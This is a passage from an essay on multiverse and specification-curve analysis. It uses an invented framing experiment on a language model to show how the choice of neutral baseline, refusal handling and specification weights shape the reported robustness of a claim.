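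The objection applies to the invented framing study. The two refusal rules give shares of different totals, so they measure different quantities. A letter and a paragraph of advice may also measure different things. If the researcher keeps only the two letter formats and drops refusals, eight specifications remain, and six of them support the claim. The two exceptions both use the deaths-first baseline, so the result still depends on which baseline is right.

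The same sorting can't remove that disagreement. The deaths-first and survivors-first versions contain the same facts, and nothing in the experiment shows that one is better. They aren't interchangeable either, since their results differ by 40 points. The right baseline is therefore uncertain, and Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend reporting results separately in such cases. Averaging the four candidates would treat them as equally good measurements of one quantity. *Inference with specification curve analysis*, a guide to the specr software, cites Del Giudice and Gangestad's doubts in explaining why the software's developers hesitated to add the joint test.

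Under strict sorting, a researcher could exclude an inconvenient baseline by declaring it inferior. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that researchers must publish their reasons for each classification, which readers can then dispute. Steegen et al. prefer to include all plausible options and to leave out alternatives only when one choice is unambiguously best. For neutral prompts, the more inclusive rule seems safer as long as the results for each baseline are kept separate, since there is rarely enough evidence to rank the candidates.

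### The list and its weights

Researchers decide which choices count as reasonable, and that decision can change the result. In the invented study, the claim holds in 54% of specifications. It would hold in 72% if the deaths-first baseline were left out, and in 44% if the survivors-first baseline were left out. A researcher could also raise the figure by adding a near copy of a favourable baseline. If a second survivors-first wording gave the same results as the first, the claim would hold in 60% of specifications with no new evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant specifications for this reason, but it can be hard to tell whether two prompts are different enough to count separately.

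Defenders of the method accept that it is subjective, and Simonsohn and colleagues admit that no list of specifications is complete, because researchers keep thinking of further options. Steegen et al. argue that reporting a single result from the same list would mislead readers more. Simonsohn and colleagues add that it is harder to slant a whole family of specifications unnoticed than to pick one convenient result. These are good arguments for publishing a multiverse, but they don't justify reading "the claim holds in 54% of specifications" as a 54% chance that the claim is true, because the percentage depends on which specifications are on the list.

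Summaries of a multiverse also depend on how the specifications are weighted. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the p-values with equal weights, and they interpret the average as the p-value of a hypothetical preregistered study whose choices were drawn at random from the list. With equal weights, the invented results average −0.5 points, slightly against the claim, even though most specifications support it. Doubling the weight of the survivors-first baseline would raise the average to +3. Rewolinski and colleagues allow researchers to weight options by plausibility, which at least makes the assumption explicit. Researchers still need a basis for choosing the weights, and the rankings cover only the decisions and options on the list.

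A long list of baselines can also make a finding look fragile for reasons that are hard to judge. Cassee and Feldt (2025), in *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, reanalysed a study of how automated testing affects code review. They identified nine decisions and ran 3,072 specifications, only six of which reproduced the published results. They had screened the alternatives and considered them equally defensible, and whether the result casts doubt on the original study depends on whether readers agree with that judgment.

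### Displaying the baseline problem

A multiverse analysis removes the baseline problem only for conclusions that hold under every candidate baseline. In the invented study, the finding that the model is sensitive to the wording holds under all of them. Which wording matters more still depends on the baseline, and the analysis can only show by how much.

Even if the results agreed across every baseline, they would not be conclusive, because all the baselines could be biased in the same direction. Suppose all four neutral prompts raise the share choosing the sure option by 5 points compared with a truly neutral one. Correcting this would lower every result by 10 points, and only six of the 24 would still be positive.

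Researchers can make agreement between baselines more informative by including ones that lean in known and opposite directions. If the claim held with both the survivors-first and the deaths-first versions, it would probably hold for anything between them. Researchers can also report the baseline value at which the conclusion changes, which is useful even to a reader who rejects all four candidate baselines. With letter-only answers and refusals dropped, the loss wording accounts for more of the framing effect whenever the baseline is above 60%, the midpoint between the two framed results.

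This multiverse is harder to deflate than the one Steegen et al. studied. Durante and colleagues could have asked women a clearer question about their relationships, because each woman either had a committed partner or did not. But if a model's preferences between the two disease programmes are incomplete, as people's may be, clearer wording would not reduce the four baselines to one.
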